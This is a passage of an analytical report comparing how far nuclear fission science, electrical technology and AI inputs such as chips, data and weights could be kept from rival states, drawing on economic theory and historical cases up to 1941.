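# Can a technology be kept from rival states? Secrecy and control in nuclear weapons, electricity and AI

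## What does it mean to keep a technology from a rival state?

Technology denial is one state's attempt to stop another from getting a technology that the first already has. To do this, governments classify research, prosecute people who pass on secrets, and refuse export licences for machines, materials and software. The United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself in the 1940s, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Electricity spread through the industrial world in the decades around 1900 with hardly any such effort to stop it.

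How far a government can keep a technology from a rival depends on which part of it the government is trying to withhold. Nuclear technology, for example, includes equations, machinists' skills, blueprints, enrichment plants and finished warheads. A good safe protects a blueprint, but not an equation that a physicist abroad can derive. The enrichment plant itself does not need to be locked away, because a spy cannot carry it home.

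### Rivalry and excludability

Economists who study public finance sort goods by two properties, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. A chip running one company's program, for example, cannot run another's at the same moment. A good is excludable to the degree that its holder can stop others from having or using it. Rival goods are usually excludable, because whoever has one can lock it up, but there are exceptions. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a parking space at a shopping centre, which is rival but in effect not excludable, because guarding it would cost too much relative to its value. Computer code is not rival, since any number of people can run the same program, but its owner can exclude many of them with copyright law or encryption.

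The central claim about technology in Romer's theory of economic growth is that it is nonrival and partly excludable. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Similarly, a rival state that steals the drawings saves the 10,000 hours of engineering but still has to find its own factory and workers.

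Nearly thirty years earlier Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, had explained why information is hard to keep to oneself. Sending it to one more person often costs very little, so a single buyer can reproduce it and break the seller's monopoly. Employees carry it from firm to firm, and using it in production reveals part of it. Arrow also points out that people can use a discovery without copying it. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, an inventor who hears of this and starts to examine chemically related metals is already using the result. Selling information also involves a paradox, because the buyer cannot know what it is worth to him until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. A firm that wants to sell its knowledge abroad therefore has to reveal some of it before signing a contract.

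Arrow thought that legal protection could only be partial, because nobody can define exactly where an item of information begins and ends. Between states, most of even that protection disappears. A rival government does not answer to the courts that enforce a patent, and its engineers can read the patent itself, which has to disclose how the invention works. A state's laws can still bind its own citizens and companies, and allies that adopt similar rules can bind theirs. Beyond that, the state has to rely on secrecy or physical possession.

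### The five stages

A state might try to control any of five parts of a technology. The first is basic science, the general knowledge of how nature or a method works, before anyone has turned it into a particular device. The second is know-how, the knowledge of how to design, make and run something. Much of it is gained only by practice, and the part that people hold as skill and cannot fully write down is called tacit knowledge. The third is the design, which is the drawing, specification or code for a particular thing. The fourth is the materials and equipment that production needs, and the fifth is the finished product.

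Basic science and designs are nonrival, and Romer counts basic research as a public good, meaning that it is also nonexcludable. Know-how comes between them in this list but is more like a machine. Romer contrasts a design with a person's ability to add. A photocopier can reproduce the design for almost nothing, but training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and neither person can be in two places at once. A rival state that copies the drawings may therefore still lack people who can work from them. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes the same problem in industry, where much of the know-how that engineers need is specialised and unpublished, so they have to develop it themselves or get it by talking to other specialists, who often work for competing firms.

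Materials and equipment are rival goods, meaning that one state's use of them prevents another's. A finished product is usually rival too, but anyone who can examine it can learn about its design.

The stages matter for policy because secrecy has drawbacks at each of them, but its benefits vary. A task force of the US Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, examined whether information should come under control at particular points in the cycle of research, development and production. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb. The task force concluded that classifying basic research achieved little, and that secrecy was most useful close to design and production. The information there consists of detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, much like what a company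 keeps from its competitors. The task force thought the Pentagon would benefit from cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. This was the opinion of nine scientists and engineers, who had professional reasons to dislike classification, and they did not count leaks. Their opinion is still useful because several of them had spent years inside the system they were criticising.

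### How a rival gets a technology

There are six main routes, and secrecy bears on them very unevenly.

Independent rediscovery means that the rival finds the same thing through its own research. Nothing leaks, so no security service can stop it. Secrecy can only slow it down, by hiding that there is something to find. *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research*, a National Academies chapter on research funding, argues that anyone who produces a result that was not achievable before has shown that a method exists, and that knowing something can be done is a long step towards discovering how.

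A state can close publication to its own scientists more easily than any other route, by classifying their papers. But it has no such power over foreign scientists, and one paper from them is enough to inform everybody.

Guards, clearances and encryption are meant to stop spying. The Defense Science Board thought that a determined and unscrupulous adversary could usually get through such barriers in an open society, given time. It thought they worked far better against friends who show restraint and against incompetents, neither of whom is much of a threat.

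People who move take their know-how with them, including what was never written down. A state can restrict what former weapons scientists may say and refuse visas to foreign students, but an open labour market constantly undermines these controls.

A rival can also buy a generator or a machine tool without knowing how to make it. To stop the sale, a state needs an export control, a law that requires a licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. The control restricts the sale of the object whether or not the method of making it is secret.

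Reverse engineering is working out how a product is made by examining or using it. Keeping the drawings secret does not help once a rival has the product. The only protection is to keep the rival from getting it, which defeats the purpose of a product meant for sale.

### How long a secret lasts

A small model shows how the routes interact. It is an illustration only, and its numbers come from no data. Suppose that a rival can get a secret in three ways, each at a constant yearly rate: *a* for independent rediscovery, *b* for spying and *c* for inference from the finished product. A rate of 0.2 means a chance of about 18 percent that the event happens within a given year. If the three are independent, then in any short interval dt a secret that has survived so far gets out with probability (*a* + *b* + *c*)dt. The chance that it survives for *t* years is then

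exp(−(*a* + *b* + *c*)*t*)

and its expected life, which is the area under that curve, is 1/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

If the yearly rates are 0.2 for rediscovery, 0.1 for spying and 0.2 for inference from the product, they add up to 0.5, so the secret lasts 2 years on average. The table compares this case with one in which hardly anyone abroad could make the discovery and the secret can't be inferred from the product.

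| Rediscovery | Spying | Inference from product | Expected life | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 years | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.2 years | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 years | 14% |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 8.3 years | 55% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 14.3 years | 70% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 50 years | 90% |

In the first case, halving the rate of spying adds less than three months to the life of the secret, and perfect security adds only six. The rival's other routes to the technology limit that life to 1/(*a* + *c*), however much the government spends on guards. In the second case, halving the rate of spying adds six years. The value of counter-espionage therefore depends mostly on how quickly the rival could get the technology by other routes.

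A Defense Science Board task force offered a real estimate to compare with these invented ones. It guessed (its own word) that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year where the information was vital. The two figures fit the model quite well. An average life of five years means a total rate of 0.2 a year, at which nearly a fifth of secrets are lost within the first year, and that is too great a risk for vital information. Elsewhere in its report, the task force was more pessimistic and called it unlikely that classified information would stay secure for as long as five years.

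The model's weakest assumption is that the rates stay constant. A rival cannot infer how a technology works from the product until it can see the product, and then inference may suddenly become easy. Rediscovery becomes more likely as science advances everywhere, and more likely still once people learn that the technology works. The routes are also not really independent, since a spy who reports only that a project exists may prompt the rival state to start its own research and rediscover the technology.

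A state usually keeps a technology secret to gain lead time, the time between its having a working technology and its rival having one. In the simplest case, this is the time the rival needs to learn the secret plus the time it needs to build. If a secret lasts 2 years and building takes another 8, the lead is 10 years. Halving the spying extends it only to about 10.2, so secrecy matters little. If building takes a few weeks, the lead lasts little longer than the secret does. Adding the two times somewhat overstates the value of secrecy, because a rival that guesses what it will need can start on its factories while it is still working out the design. The lead is then closer to the longer of the two times than to their sum, and a secret that gets out before the factories are ready adds nothing to it.

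### What a bomb, a power system and an AI model consist of

The basic science of a fission bomb is the physics of the chain reaction that releases its energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Making the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, takes the most industry. Enrichment plants separate two almost identical forms of uranium. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which chemical plants then extract from the spent fuel. The design specifies how to bring the fissile material together fast enough for the reaction to run before the device blows itself apart. Know-how covers the metalworking, explosives and electronics needed to turn the design into a weapon, and some of it is tacit. The finished weapon is kept under guard by an owner who hopes never to use it.

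An electrical system is spread over a whole country. Generators turn motion into current, transformers and lines carry it, and lamps, motors and appliances use it. The basic science is electromagnetism, which Romer uses as his example of knowledge that academic institutions produced before private firms turned it into goods. The main materials are ordinary ones such as copper and iron. Each part is of little use alone, since a generator earns nothing without lines and customers, so most of the work of acquiring the technology is building the whole system and learning to run it. Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy.

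A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists what goes into a model. Data is the raw material, often text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the methods and source code that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used for training, supplied by thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. All three require skilled people, or talent. After training, the weights are a file. Running a single copy takes far less computing power than training did (perhaps a few dozen chips, by the paper's estimate), and the owner can run many copies at once.

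Sastry and colleagues also rated each of these parts for excludability. They rated compute high; data, talent and trained models medium; and algorithms low. Compute is highly excludable, they argue, because users reach a chip through a network, and whoever possesses the chip can cut the connection or the power. A hacker who breaks in can use the chip for a while, but the owner can shut him out after noticing, and he can't take the chip with him. A chip's capacity is also finite, so computing power that one party is using is unavailable to anyone else.

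Data and algorithms have none of these properties. Their owner can keep them private at first, but once someone has downloaded a paper, it can circulate easily even if the original host deletes it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an algorithm for encrypting messages. They also worry that such rules in general may hold back law-abiding researchers at home while foreign ones ignore them. They observe that a trained model's weights can spread online if the developer releases them, and that hackers or insiders could steal them if it does not. Models presumably get the medium grade because a developer can, for a time, keep the weights on its own machines and let customers use the model remotely. Sastry and colleagues give less of an argument for talent, but they note that civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do with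 people, outside special cases such as visas.

These grades are judgements, and some seem inconsistent. Sastry and colleagues describe both published data and published algorithms as digital public goods with low excludability, yet they give data the higher grade. Trained models get a single grade, which has to cover both closely guarded files and open-weight models, which are hardly excludable because anyone may download their weights. The paper also argues for governing AI through compute, and it rates compute high on all four of the properties it considers. None of this makes the ranking wrong. Rivalry by itself would predict most of it, since chips are the only physical objects on the list.

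AI fits the five stages a little awkwardly. Talent corresponds to know-how and compute to equipment, while algorithms belong partly to basic science and partly to design. Data is the raw material, but anyone with access can copy it. Unlike a warhead, the finished product is a file, so someone who steals the weights can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow.

### When a benefit reaches rivals anyway

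Whether a state can keep others out is one matter, and where the benefits of a technology end up is another. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, take up the second. They want to know which goods and technologies deserve attention from the top of government, and they propose a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on someone other than the party making the decision, so that firms or individual armed services left to themselves will invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalization, in this unusual sense, is the degree to which the externality favours one nation over its rivals. Because the factors multiply, a zero in any of them makes the whole product zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can make or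 buy it so easily that it has no strategic externality. Publications in basic science are important and generate large spillovers, and Ding and Dafoe score them zero on nationalization because those spillovers reach rivals too. Integrated circuits since 1980 score on all three. (The ones and zeros simplify what they regard as continuous quantities.)

Ding and Dafoe class electricity between 1890 and 1920 as a strategic asset because it lifts a whole economy, even though its science was public. A country can benefit from a technology without keeping the knowledge behind it from others. A railway makes the towns along its track more productive, and a power grid does the same for the factories connected to it. Ding and Dafoe argue that the spillovers from many such innovations cluster geographically even when the technology crosses borders, so the country that builds first and most widely can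 pull ahead of a rival with the same knowledge.

They also describe advantages that persist without much secrecy. In some industries, experience and scale accumulate until newcomers cannot catch up. Their military example is the stealth fighter. Drawing on work by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, they argue that the necessary knowledge has built up in whole organisations, and that a rival could not obtain it by buying licences, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

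The formula is a poor guide to what a state should deny its rivals, and Ding and Dafoe do not offer it as one. Nuclear weapons may score low on it, because governments already give them all the attention they need. This report uses the formula to show that a state can fail to keep a technology from a rival and still come out ahead.

### Four features for a comparison

Four features account for much of the difference between nuclear weapons, electricity and AI. One is the number of foreign groups able to make the discovery. If ten foreign laboratories would each make it at a rate of 0.05 a year, their combined rate is 0.5 a year, so the first discovery takes an average of two years. If that laboratory publishes, the other nine have the result too. A government that holds a secret rarely knows how many such laboratories there are.

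A technology is also harder to keep from a rival if using it reveals how to make it. A customer can take a generator apart to see how it is built. A nuclear explosion shows that a bomb is possible but does not reveal its design. The Defense Science Board counted the knowledge that a bomb is possible among the truly important discoveries that nobody has managed to keep secret. An AI company can sell a model's answers while keeping the weights on its own computers, although a rival may be able to train its own model on those answers, a technique known as distillation.

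Even after the ideas behind a technology have spread, a state may still control a chokepoint, meaning a material, machine or supplier that the technology cannot do without and that few parties control. In the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. Ding and Dafoe put Chile's share of world nitrate production at almost 80 percent. German industry responded by making nitrates from the air, so a chokepoint lasts only as long as there is no substitute. States can also misjudge which materials are scarce. Planners in the 1940s hoped to corner the supply of uranium ore, which later turned out to be plentiful and fairly widespread. For advanced AI chips, Sastry and colleagues point to TSMC, which makes the large majority of them and depends on a single supplier, ASML, for its lithography machines.

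The last feature is whether the technology's value comes from selling it widely. A bomb is worth less to its owner when others have one too, so all the owner's interests lie in keeping it from them. A company that makes generators earns money by selling them, whether the customer is foreign or domestic. Each foreign sale gives the buyer the product and much of its design, and a government that wants to prevent this has to act against the wishes of its own exporters.

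## Why was electricity not kept from rival states?

Electricity would have been hard to withhold at almost every stage, and few of those who could have tried wanted to. The physics was published decades before the industry existed, several countries had people who could develop it further, and the firms that built the equipment wanted foreign customers. Britain, which had banned the export of many kinds of machinery until 1843, did not try to restrict generators in the same way.

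### Published science and foreign customers

Alessandro Volta described the first battery in a letter to the Royal Society in London in 1800. William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle, two Londoners who saw the letter early, built a battery and used it to split water into hydrogen and oxygen before the society had printed Volta's account. Volta showed the battery in Paris in 1801, although Britain and France were at war. In 1831 Michael Faraday found that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces a current, which is the principle of the generator. He published the result, and in 1832 Hippolyte Pixii, a Paris instrument maker, built a hand-cranked generator. James Clerk Maxwell set out the mathematical theory in the 1860s and 1870s. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, so a government that wanted to keep this science to itself would have had to start some fifty years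 before anyone knew what it would be used for.

If any one inventor had kept his work secret, it would have made little difference. The self-exciting dynamo, a generator that powers its own magnets with part of the current it produces, made electricity cheap. Werner Siemens in Berlin and Charles Wheatstone and Samuel Alfred Varley in England all developed it within a few months of each other in 1866 and 1867.

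Patents did not stop designs from spreading abroad either. Thomas Edison's American patent of 1880 publicly described his lamp, a carbon filament in a glass bulb with the air pumped out. Inventors also took out patents abroad, but mostly to collect money from foreign users. Buyers could also learn from the equipment itself. In 1885 George Westinghouse imported transformers of a European design and a Siemens generator to Pittsburgh, and his engineer William Stanley worked from them to develop a better transformer.

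Manufacturers themselves spread much of the technology abroad. Siemens had branches in St Petersburg and London by the end of the 1850s. Emil Rathenau, a Berlin engineer, saw Edison's lighting at the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881, bought the German rights and founded the company that became AEG. It soon competed around the world with General Electric, the successor to Edison's companies. Westinghouse built a large factory in Manchester around 1900, and General Electric bought into a Tokyo lamp maker in 1905. The firms sometimes tried to exclude one another by dividing up markets, but customers in those markets could still buy generators.

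The dates at which public supply began show how little a head start was worth. (Historians disagree about some of these "firsts", depending on how large and how public a station had to be.)

| Place | Public supply began | Builder or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Godalming, England | 1881 | Local contractors with Siemens equipment |
| Holborn Viaduct, London | January 1882 | Edison's English company |
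| Shanghai | July 1882 | A company of foreign residents |
| Pearl Street, New York | September 1882 | Edison's New York company |
| Milan | 1883 | An Italian company using Edison's system |
| Berlin | 1885 | A subsidiary of Rathenau's company |
| Tokyo | 1887 | Tokyo Electric Light Company |

A determined government could perhaps have kept a few details of construction from foreigners for some years by reserving dynamos for arsenals and warships and posting guards. But it would then have had no electric trams, aluminium works or motor-driven factories, which brought most of the gain from electricity. A public supply runs under streets and into houses, and thousands of fitters, station engineers and factory managers have to understand it, so keeping the technology secret from Germany would have meant keeping it from nearly everyone in Britain.

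### What the adoption lag measures

Most countries were far slower to adopt electricity than the ones in the table. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. For electricity alone, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimates an average of 49 years across 73 countries. The median country took 54 years, until 1936, and a tenth of the countries took 71 years or more.

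A wait of half a century looks like the work of a well-kept secret, so it matters what the number measures. It is not the wait for a first power station. Comin and Hobijn count electricity as invented in 1882, when Pearl Street opened, and by that standard Shanghai had no lag at all. They infer the adoption date from the shape of a curve instead. In the 2008 draft of their article, the equation is

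m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + error

Here m is the logarithm of the electricity a country generates, y the logarithm of its total output, y − l the logarithm of its output per head, and t the year. The numbers μ and α are set in advance. The adoption date is T, and the lag is T minus 1882.

The model identifies the adoption date, T, from the term ln(t − T). Its slope is 1/(t − T), which is 0.2 five years after adoption and 0.02 after fifty. If electricity output is growing fast for a country's income and that growth is slowing quickly, the model puts adoption in the recent past. If output has settled into a steady trend, the model puts adoption long ago. β₁ absorbs the level of electricity use, so that level does not affect the estimated date. The method takes β₂ and β₃ from American data and assumes that they hold everywhere, which is a strong assumption. Comin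 and Hobijn excluded about a third of the results because they were either too imprecise to use or put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

This calculation does not identify a cause. In the model, a country adopts a new production method once the gain covers a fixed cost, and a single parameter stands for every barrier that raises that cost, so secrecy would lengthen the lag in the same way as expensive capital. The best evidence against secrecy as the cause comes from the United States, where Edison and Westinghouse were based and nobody was hiding the technology from manufacturers. Yet according to synthesis.cc's *Diffusion of new technologies* (2011), a blog post quoting its author's own book, electric motors took nearly two decades after their demonstration to reach 5 percent of American manufacturing and another two decades to reach 50 percent. The figures are rough,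 but the reason for the delay is well known. A factory of the 1880s drove all its machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, and to get the full benefit of electricity the owner had to give each machine its own motor and often rebuild the factory.

The pattern across countries also suggests that secrecy did not cause the delay. If it had, the inventors' rivals should have waited longest, but Germany was among the first to adopt electricity, and the countries that waited until the 1930s or later were mostly poor ones that nobody regarded as a threat. Other technologies that were just as open spread as slowly or more slowly. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 51 years for the telephone and 78 for passenger railways. Comin and Hobijn find that Japan's lag for steamships, which were invented before the country opened up, was as long as those in Latin America. For technologies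 invented in the nineteenth century, which Japan took up after its political revolution of 1867–68, its lags were comparable to those of other industrial countries. This change followed Japan's own reforms and did not require any foreign government to release secrets.

In an earlier version of their work, covering 19 technologies in 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn attributed the important lags in adoption largely to a lack of education and openness to trade. Fink and colleagues list skills, finance and supporting infrastructure among the factors that generally slow diffusion. These all apply fairly strongly to electricity, since a country has to pay for generators and a grid before anyone can use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that even after developing economies adopted electricity, they used it only about 46 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

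### Ding's case for spreading it at home

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book also centres on the idea that a country can pull ahead of rivals that have the same knowledge by using that knowledge more widely. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out his argument and their objections to it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replied in the same journal issue.

Ding thinks that the rise of great powers depends less on where a technology is invented than on how widely it is used. In the usual account, based on leading sectors, a country dominates a new industry, such as chemicals or electrical goods, and that industry's profits and growth carry it past its rivals. In Ding's account, a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity, and the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to use it in every sector. He calls the schools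 and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". Germany around 1900 had the star chemists, but the United States spread basic chemical processes through many industries and pulled ahead. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy.

Electricity fits Ding's theory well, but his American case rests mainly on machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts, which he credits with the surge in American productivity in the late nineteenth century. This is a sensible choice, because if motors had reached only about 5 percent of manufacturing by around 1900, they can't explain why the United States was already overtaking Britain. Electricity may have widened the American lead later.

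Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objects that Ding's theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can reliably say in advance which technology will be general-purpose. He adds that if the benefits take decades to arrive, the outcome is settled long before any politician has a reason to care, and that the book leaves out the politics of who wins and who loses. Wei and Solingen worry that the argument is circular, because unless Ding specifies beforehand which institutions spread a technology well, he risks judging them by whether it spread. Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people, and later because it had grown complacent. Seow, a historian, asks who decides what counts as successful diffusion, since technical systems tend to look more coherent from a distance than they are.

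Ding concedes part of this. He says he does not specify the institutions because their form has changed, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, although their function has stayed the same. On prediction, he cites work that measures how general a technology is by counting how many different classes of patent use its vocabulary. He argues against Kang that Japan's challenge was real, because its economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, with output per head at about 85 percent of the American level. He answers the complaint that politicians cannot plan so far ahead by saying that they could at least avoid harming themselves. He gives the example of American officials who are so intent on stopping AI advances from leaking to China that they turn away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of engineers.

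The patent count is a partial answer to Drezner, but the point about institutions is not really an answer to Wei and Solingen, because a function that can take any form is hard to test. Ding's main claim is still hard to dispute for electricity, since every country could have the dynamo, yet they ended up with very different amounts of electric power.

The military benefits also depended on how the technology was used. Ding and Dafoe give the example of radar, which Germany began to develop early and at first did better than Britain. The German navy told the air force nothing about its work, and no one connected the radar stations to the fighter squadrons. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected them but no fighters took off. Britain had weaker equipment but had built it into a working air defence system. *Engines of Power*, a later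 article by Ding and Dafoe, takes electricity as its main case of a general-purpose technology changing armed forces. It argues that electricity's effects were broad and slow, that many came indirectly through a more productive economy, and that they favoured militaries backed by a strong electrical industry.

### Cables, gutta-percha and magnetos

Wei and Solingen also ask whether dependence on foreign suppliers can create bottlenecks that a theory about domestic institutions will miss, a question Ding's reply does not address. Dependence on foreign suppliers did create such bottlenecks in electricity, in at least two places, although the science behind both was as public as the rest of electrical science.

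The first was the submarine telegraph. A cable on the sea bed needs an insulator that keeps out salt water under pressure, and for most of a century the only good one was gutta-percha, the dried sap of trees that grow in the Malay Peninsula and the islands around it. Some of the trees stood in Dutch territory, but the main market was British Singapore. British companies also had the factories, the specialised ships and the experience of laying ocean cables. British owners held about two-thirds of the world's submarine cable in the early 1890s and still held more than half in 1908.

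Germany took a long time to become even partly independent of British cables. British ships and factories had been making and laying sea cables since the early 1850s. The German cable to New York that opened in 1900 came from a British manufacturer, and only the second, finished in 1904, was German-made. Owning cables was not enough, because Britain could cut them. On 5 August 1914, the first morning of the war, a British ship cut the German lines that ran through the English Channel. Germany then had to rely on radio and on other countries' cables. British codebreakers intercepted messages on both, including the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance. Sea cables continued to need gutta-percha for insulation until polyethylene replaced it, from around the time of the Second World War.

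In the other case, Britain depended on Germany. A magneto makes the spark that ignites the fuel in a petrol engine. It is a small generator in which a magnet and a coil turn relative to each other, using the principle Faraday published in 1831. Before 1914, nearly all the magnetos in British vehicles and aircraft came from Robert Bosch's company in Stuttgart. When the war cut off the supply, British firms had samples to copy and understood the physics, but they had little practice in making the magnets, windings and insulation precisely enough. The armed forces used existing stocks and American imports, and British factories did not produce dependable aircraft magnetos in quantity until the middle years of the war.

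Ding and Dafoe class such dependence as an externality because, if the supply stops, most of the harm falls on the nation rather than on the importing firm. They consider it dangerous only for goods that a state must keep buying and cannot easily replace. A country can keep running the power stations it already has even if the supplier turns hostile, but an air force at war needs new magnetos every month.

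The gutta-percha chokepoint lasted much longer than the magneto shortage, which was mostly solved by a few years of urgent practice because the missing ingredient was know-how. Gutta-percha depended on a tree, factories and a fleet, which practice alone could not supply. The same question of how long a substitute takes applies to advanced AI chips, which also depend on a few suppliers.

Bosch and the British cable makers had gained their position by selling to foreigners. Foreign customers depended on these companies because they had bought from them for years and had seen no reason to build their own factories. If the German government had banned magneto exports in 1904, British engineers would have had ten years before the war to learn to make magnetos.

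## Could the science of nuclear fission have been kept secret?

Nobody tried to hide the science of electricity, but a handful of physicists tried to hide the science of nuclear fission within weeks of its discovery. They had no government behind them and were too late to hide the discovery itself. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium struck by neutrons turns into much lighter elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting in two. All four had published by February 1939. Hahn and Strassmann also worked in Germany, the country the physicists most wanted to keep from learning about fission.

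What the physicists could still hide was whether fission releases enough new neutrons to keep itself going. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction *p* of them split another nucleus. Each fission then causes

k = ν*p*

further fissions, and a chain reaction needs k to be at least 1. If ν is 2, half of the neutrons have to split another nucleus. If it is 3.5, 29 percent is enough. Anyone who knew ν had a fair idea of how hard a reactor would be to build, and at the start of 1939 nobody had measured it.

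### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis took power, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought the reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

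When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi, who put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that secrecy might become necessary and that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group and Szilard's had just found the same thing at Columbia, and estimated about two neutrons per fission.

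Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number was still unpublished, and on 31 March his friends cabled a proper plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but went along with the plan.

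Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his group's results. He believed in open science, and he expected that if his group held back, somebody else would publish first and the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal for secrecy came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics. The French had also seen an American press release which wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced the main French result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

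Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded, which seems generous. One good laboratory could wreck the pact by leaving it, and every laboratory had a reason to leave. Paris and Columbia had also detected the neutrons within weeks of each other, so a German or Soviet group would probably have done so before long. Once the number was published, it took less than a year for groups in several countries to see that a reactor might be possible. Weart lists groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union that had each concluded by February 1940, without publishing it, that a reactor would run if someone could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons down.

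### The journals close in 1940

The outbreak of war in September 1939 ended publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany, but American journals continued to publish on it. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. Szilard also pressed the government's uranium committee for a rule on publication, and an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

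In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he was about to publish. Turner argued that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium, which is useless as an explosive, into a new element that would probably fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard got him to delay the paper. Then the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* carried a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the step before plutonium on the same route, but had not connected it with fission.

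Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a National Research Council committee. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a short list of researchers, promising the authors that their papers would be published later with the original date. Within a few weeks, the censorship of American fission research was complete. Breit's offer to authors was much like the one Szilard had made the year before, but Breit had fewer people to persuade because he could go through the editors, and by then France was falling. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

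Censorship did not keep the plutonium route from Germany for long. According to Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, Werner Heisenberg told political leaders in 1942 that plutonium could be used as an explosive, as could the rare form of uranium. This was three years before anyone outside the secret projects could have read about it. Had Turner's paper been published, it might have saved the Germans some months.

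### Graphite

The stronger case for secrecy rests on a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which Szilard kept out of print in the spring of 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon's absorption cross-section, a measure of the chance that a nucleus captures a neutron, was 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but the head of Fermi's department later asked Fermi to keep it secret.

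In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured graphite's neutron absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. A German calculation put the upper limit for a working reactor at 7.8. Germany turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it and never got a reactor running. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

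Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the usual version of this story. They went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the results. Both sides used the same method, which was to let neutrons spread through a mass of graphite and measure the typical distance L that they travelled before capture. The absorption is then

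σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²)

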